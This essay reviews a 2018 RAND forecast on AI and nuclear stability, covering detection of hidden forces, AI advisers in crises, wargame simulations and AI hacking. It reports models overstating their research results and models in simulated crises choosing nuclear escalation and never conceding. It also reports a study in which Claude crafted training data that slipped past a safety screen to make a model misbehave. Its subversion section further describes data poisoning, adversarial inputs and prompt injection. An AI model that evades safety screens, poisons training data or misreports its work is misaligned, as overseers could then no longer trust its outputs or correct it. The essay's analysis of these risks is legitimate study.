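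Geist had returned to the limits of computers in a 2025 RAND report, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, which proposes a framework for finding fundamental limits on artificial general intelligence. Any part of that report or the book that assumes exponential time for 3-SAT would now need revision. But complexity is only one possible source of such limits, and Vermeer and Heitzenrater's *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* also draws on information theory and the difficulty of manipulating the physical world. A faster algorithm cannot recover the position of a launcher that no sensor has detected or, by itself, determine that a report is a lie.

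### Submarines and faster research

Other analysts expect AI to favor the side searching for hidden forces. Lin quotes Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, who worries that sensors everywhere, combined with large-scale data analysis, could make even mobile missiles and submarines vulnerable. James Johnson, who writes on AI and nuclear strategy, thinks AI could make the hunt for mobile nuclear forces faster, cheaper and more effective.

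The hardest case for Geist is one in which AI speeds up the invention of new sensors. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and two colleagues at OpenAI (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast, so that by 2040 the field has made a century's progress. The United States plans twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one first deployed, detection science would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life. Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a prediction.

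Geist's argument about computation doesn't answer this, because a new sensor might pick up a signal strong enough to need little analysis. His better reply is about deception. According to Insight Turkey, he argues that the techniques that might find a submarine are also the most powerful tools for defeating the search. That is persuasive if both sides have similar AI, but less so if one side has a large lead, or if the finder can replace its sensors every few years while the hider has to keep the same submarines for decades. The hider could still add decoys and jammers to an old submarine, but it would first have to learn what the new sensor detects.

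### What recent wars show about hiding

Wartime claims of destroying mobile launchers have been unreliable. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. The US Air Force's own survey later found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed even one, and some of the targets were decoys or ordinary trucks.

Israel seems to have done much better against Iran in June 2025. Its military said it had put about 200 launchers out of action, roughly half of Iran's total. Both numbers are Israeli estimates that haven't been independently confirmed, and Iran was still firing on the morning of the ceasefire. Israeli aircraft could fly over much of western Iran with little opposition, so their weapons had a short distance to travel. This fits the 2018 model, in which being close matters so much, but it doesn't show how much AI contributed.

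Russia and China would be much harder targets. An attacker could not expect to patrol freely over either country before a nuclear war. Iran also revealed where its launchers were by firing from them day after day, whereas a second-strike force can hold its fire until it is needed. Most importantly, Israel could tolerate missing half the launchers because Iran's missiles carried conventional warheads.

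Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases on June 1, 2025 came closer to a nuclear arsenal. Ukraine's security service said that 117 drones took part and hit 41 aircraft, but American officials told Reuters that at most 20 were hit and about 10 destroyed. Some of the aircraft were long-range bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. However, they stood in the open at well-known bases, so Ukraine didn't have to find them, and the attack didn't involve Russia's submarines or mobile launchers. Ukraine did hide its own drones, smuggling them into Russia in trucks, and Geist and Blumenthal had warned that better deception would sometimes help attackers.

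Cheap decoys and camouflage have had mixed results in the same war. Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post in 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles, though the claim comes from the side that built them. Russian crews laid tires on the wings of some bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that this could prevent image-recognition software from identifying an aircraft. The tires would do little against a drone pilot watching a video feed. In *The Future of Deception in War* (2025), which draws on several research visits to Ukraine, Ryan and Singer conclude that deception keeps its value in war while new technology changes how armies plan and carry it out.

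China is preparing for the contest that Geist describes. New America's *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (2025) reports that the Chinese army trains troops to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data to an enemy's AI. Chinese commanders also practice noticing when their own systems are wrong. The training is for military forces in general, and no one outside China knows how well these methods would protect its nuclear missiles.

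## AI as an adviser in nuclear decisions

In the second half of their 2018 forecast, Geist and Lohn considered how AI might affect a government's own judgment. They thought the United States was unlikely to let AI control its launchers or command systems. But computer programs, simulations and data analysis already inform human decisions, and AI could gain influence in the same way.

### From winning games to giving advice

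Geist and Lohn based their reasoning on AI's progress in games. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the world champion at Go, a game in which players take turns and the rules define every move. DeepMind was already working on StarCraft, a computer war game in which players also manage supplies and infrastructure. Geist and Lohn thought it reasonable to expect that by 2040 AI could play parts of military wargames better than any human. Once it did, they thought, commanders would probably rate its suggestions at least as highly as those of human advisers, and this trust might be unjustified.

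By 2019 DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, ranked above 99.8 percent of active human players. Nuclear wargames are harder to judge because there is no agreed way to score a crisis. The designers have to make up the scoring rules, and a program may win by exploiting them.

In 2015 Geist reviewed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The review, which Transcend Media Service republished as *Is Artificial Intelligence Really an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), describes EURISKO, a program that entered a national tournament in 1981 with a fleet of imaginary warships. Experienced players laughed at the fleet, but it beat all of theirs because EURISKO had found a combination of loopholes in the rules. The organizers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a completely different strategy, though a real admiral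 would have learned little from either fleet.

Geist and Lohn also worried that AI's success at everyday tasks would give people a confidence in it that was not justified in nuclear war. People were already letting AI choose their driving routes and answer simple emails. Some workshop participants were sure that leaders would never let a computer influence a nuclear decision, while others could imagine getting used to it. Their views seemed to differ by age, though Geist and Lohn call this evidence anecdotal.

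Psychologists have found that people trust imperfect software too much. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) cites an experiment in which people monitored a system, some of them with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that it did not point out, and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In 2003, misplaced confidence in how American Patriot missile batteries identified aircraft led to deadly friendly fire.

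If AI gains a new ability in peacetime, engineers may have time to make the system more reliable, or at least learn its limits, and so get through the risky early period that the workshop participants feared. Horowitz agrees that the early period is the riskiest, but he expects a second problem later. After some accidents, officers may trust the software too little and ignore it when it correctly identifies a false alarm.

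### Fewer false alarms and a shared adviser

Geist and Lohn also saw ways AI could make nuclear war less likely. It might make early-warning systems more reliable than the Soviet one that reported a nonexistent attack in 1983. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system had malfunctioned and told his superiors so. Horowitz adds that faster detection of a launch would give leaders more time to think.

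Better warning systems would still need someone like Petrov. Suppose that a system gives one false alarm every ten years and that a real attack comes once in a thousand years. About 1 percent of alarms are then real. If AI cuts false alarms to one a century, about 9 percent are real. Ten alarms out of eleven would still be false, but hardly any officer would have experienced one, and the next might be easier to believe. (These rates are invented.)

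AI could also improve intelligence. If the United States could see an attack on its allies coming, it might reassure them with a smaller arsenal, which would in turn reassure its rivals. Geist and Lohn thought this would take luck, because the rivals would need equally good intelligence and peaceful intentions, and their confidence in the software would have to be justified. A government that believed it could predict escalation might also take more risks.

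Geist and Lohn's boldest suggestion was to give the adversary a copy of the software that advises on escalation, so that each side could see what would provoke the other. The adversary might then do everything short of provoking a response, or look for ways to fool the software. Geist and Lohn replied that the software should be secure even if an enemy obtains it, because it would be dangerous to assume that none ever will.

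This idea looks less promising for today's language models than for a program with fixed rules. A language model's advice can change with the wording of a question, and a rival with a copy of the model would still lack the secret intelligence that the model's owner feeds into it.

### AI progress since 2018

Geist and Lohn based their forecast on a middle ground, fallible AI. They judged that it had more expert support than superintelligence, which most AI experts did not seem to consider imminent or inevitable.

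Geist had been blunter in 2015, when he wrote that Bostrom was offering an unworkable solution to "a problem that probably does not exist". Bostrom thought a machine might improve its own intelligence so quickly that it went from human level to overwhelming power in days or even minutes. Geist replied that AI researchers had already tried to build self-improving programs and had learned that a program's power came mainly from what it knew, so it could not become superintelligent just by refining its reasoning. Adding knowledge would not be enough either, he argued, because the program would take longer and longer to use it. He expected these diminishing returns to prevent a sudden superintelligence, but not human-level AI.

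He also doubted that a superintelligence could reliably keep the goals its designers gave it. To become more intelligent, it would have to invent new concepts, and restating its goals in those concepts might change the goals' meaning. He thought the goals would probably drift toward some equivalent of survival and reproduction. So even in 2015, Geist was skeptical about superintelligence but not confident that people could control advanced AI.

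Later events have undercut some of Geist's skepticism. He mocked a scenario in which an AI solves the protein folding problem and uses the result to build deadly nanotechnology. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted most of the protein structures in a standard test about as accurately as laboratory experiments. AlphaFold did not build nanotechnology, and it learned from a large public collection of experimentally determined structures, which supports Geist's point about knowledge.

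The review also describes a prediction by the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell that a computer would prove an important new theorem by 1967. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 that he had found with the company's AI, Claude.

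AI also now speeds up AI research. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with the research. This is a form of the self-improvement that Geist thought earlier programs had discredited, though it is far slower than an explosion that lasts minutes.

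Today's models still fit the middle ground of the 2018 study. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The better model achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and both overstated their results, which is a serious fault in an adviser.

The middle ground may not last until 2040, though. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that is roughly right, the study's main assumption could be out of date for most of the period it covers. Geist and Lohn set superintelligence aside because it would make nuclear policy irrelevant. But a government might threaten war merely because it believed a rival was about to build superintelligence,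 and their argument about the power of beliefs would apply there too.

In 2015 Geist called superintelligence mostly a distraction, but he now writes about advanced AI as something to prepare for. He is one of five authors of *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a RAND paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work. The paper describes a debate between people who want rapid progress and people who see AI as an existential threat. It argues that humanity will benefit from AI only if people keep meaningful agency alongside it, which in turn depends on enough stability between rivals.

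Geist still argues that AI has limits, most recently in his 2025 work on what superintelligent computers cannot do. In *The Ecology of AI Risk* (2026), Geist, Meyer and colleagues derive three indicators of risk from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems. That approach has something in common with Geist's earlier idea that an AI's goals might evolve.

### Human control and what it leaves out

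In November 2024, Biden and Xi said that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement included no definitions or provisions for inspections. It rules out giving that decision to AI, which Geist and Lohn already considered unlikely, but still allows AI to advise the people who decide.

The United States goes further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. An officer could still meet this requirement by passing on a computer's assessment with little time to question it. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve decision-making in nuclear command but must never make the decisions. His position would allow an adviser of the kind the 2018 study describes.

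According to Horowitz, France, China, Britain and the United States have said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. He does not list Russia. Geist and Lohn cite Russian media accounts that Perimetr, the Soviet system for passing on launch authority, still exists and uses some kind of AI, but those accounts don't establish what the AI does.

Armed forces use AI to help choose conventional targets. Schuyler Moore of US Central Command said in 2024 that machine learning had helped narrow down targets for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy also includes AI for battle planning. No confirmed public case exists of AI advising a president or nuclear commander on escalation, so this part of the forecast is still open. Conventional uses of AI may still affect nuclear decisions, because leaders would base those decisions partly on what conventional commanders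 told them.

Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike force, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that could let a crisis escalate at machine speed. If its weapons will survive an attack, it can wait and check the warning. A government that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes has more reason to accept an unreliable system that reacts faster. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted to automate than the United States.

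The evidence from bombers gives this some support. In 2016 the general in charge of American bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21, particularly because it would carry nuclear weapons. Russian sources, by contrast, have speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers. But Russia also considers itself weaker in conventional forces, which might explain its interest equally well. Horowitz himself says the evidence is still to come.

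If he is right, the two dangers in the 2018 study are linked. A government that believed, even mistakenly, that AI could find its mobile launchers would have a stronger motive to automate its warning and launch systems.

### The King's College London simulations

With so little evidence from real governments, researchers have turned to simulated crises. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

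On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement, and both sides moved at the same time.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself. Payne gives the same percentage for a different measure, games in which both sides made nuclear threats or displays. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation randomly escalated a lesser nuclear action to represent an accident.

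The game's rules help explain the high rate of nuclear use. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. Gemini chose all-out war in a scenario described to players as one where whoever struck first would probably survive and failing to act first meant "certain destruction". The models were also playing characters, one of them described in the instructions as unpredictable and dramatic.

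Even so, the rules cannot explain everything. The models had eight ways to make concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model used any of them, even when losing badly. The models also differed under the same rules. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the time limit may not be the only cause.

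That difference is probably the most useful result for judging an AI adviser. Officials who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have thought it cautious, and might have been badly surprised by how it acted as a deadline approached. Any test of such an adviser should vary the deadline and the wording as well as the crisis.

We can learn much less from the games about what leaders would do with the advice. The models made the decisions themselves, with no human to ask for other options or reject a recommendation. No people played the same games for comparison, though Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. A better test would give AI advice to some groups of experienced officials and not to others. Payne's exact percentages deserve little weight because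 they come from only 21 games, played by models that are already out of date.

Geist has also studied similar problems with other methods. RAND lists a 2024 volume on wargames in a series about the limits of AI for warfighters, and two 2025 reports on ROMANCER, the RAND Ontological Model for Assessing Nuclear Crisis Escalation Risk. In computing, an ontology is an explicit description of the things in a field and how they are related. Users can inspect and dispute such a description much more easily than what a language model has learned about war.

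### Subversion and AI as a hacker

An AI adviser that performs well in tests may still fail when an enemy tries to mislead it. Geist and Lohn describe three ways an enemy could do this. The first is hacking, which could alter the data going into the system or its conclusions before they reach the screen.

The second is to corrupt the training data. An insider could replace some of it, or an enemy could plant errors in public sources. An enemy could also set a false precedent by its own behavior, for example by repeating a harmless exercise until the software learns to ignore it. Egypt misled human analysts in this way before it attacked Israel in 1973. There is very little real data on nuclear war, so the developers of an adviser would have to rely heavily on simulations and exercises. Geist and Lohn point out that human experts face the same shortage.

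In the third, the enemy manipulates the inputs of a finished system. Researchers had already made image-recognition programs misclassify pictures by changing them too slightly for a person to notice. To fool an AI nuclear adviser, an enemy might have to move forces or issue statements in a particular order, but it would not necessarily need access to the software.

The consequences of a mistaken belief about an AI adviser depend on who holds it. A government may follow bad advice because it wrongly thinks its system is sound. An enemy may attack because it wrongly thinks it has found a pattern of missile launches that the system will classify as safe.

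All three weaknesses remain. In Anthropic's *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small model misbehave. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts. Inputs are also a problem because language models can mistake text in a document for an instruction. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in 2025 that developers may never fully fix this. A military system that accepts only a narrow range of data would be harder to fool but less useful as a general adviser.

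Geist and Lohn wrote about AI mainly as a target of hackers. Their much briefer treatment of AI as a hacker now looks like the study's most important omission. Geist's 2015 review lists hacking among the "superpowers" that Bostrom expected of a superintelligence. AI has since become very good at hacking without being superintelligent.

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Four days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the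 cryptography that protects the internet.

Nuclear command networks are much better protected than an ordinary company's, and many are cut off from the internet, so these results do not show that AI could break into one. But a government that suspected an intruder might stop trusting its warning data or fear that it could not send a launch order. It would then be under the same pressure to act early as a government that feared losing its missiles. It might also be unable to tell whether the intruder was spying or preparing an attack.

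AI can also help defenders. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude has written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries. Such proofs can rule out certain programming errors that hackers exploit, but they don't prevent an enemy from deceiving an AI adviser by moving real forces in a misleading pattern.
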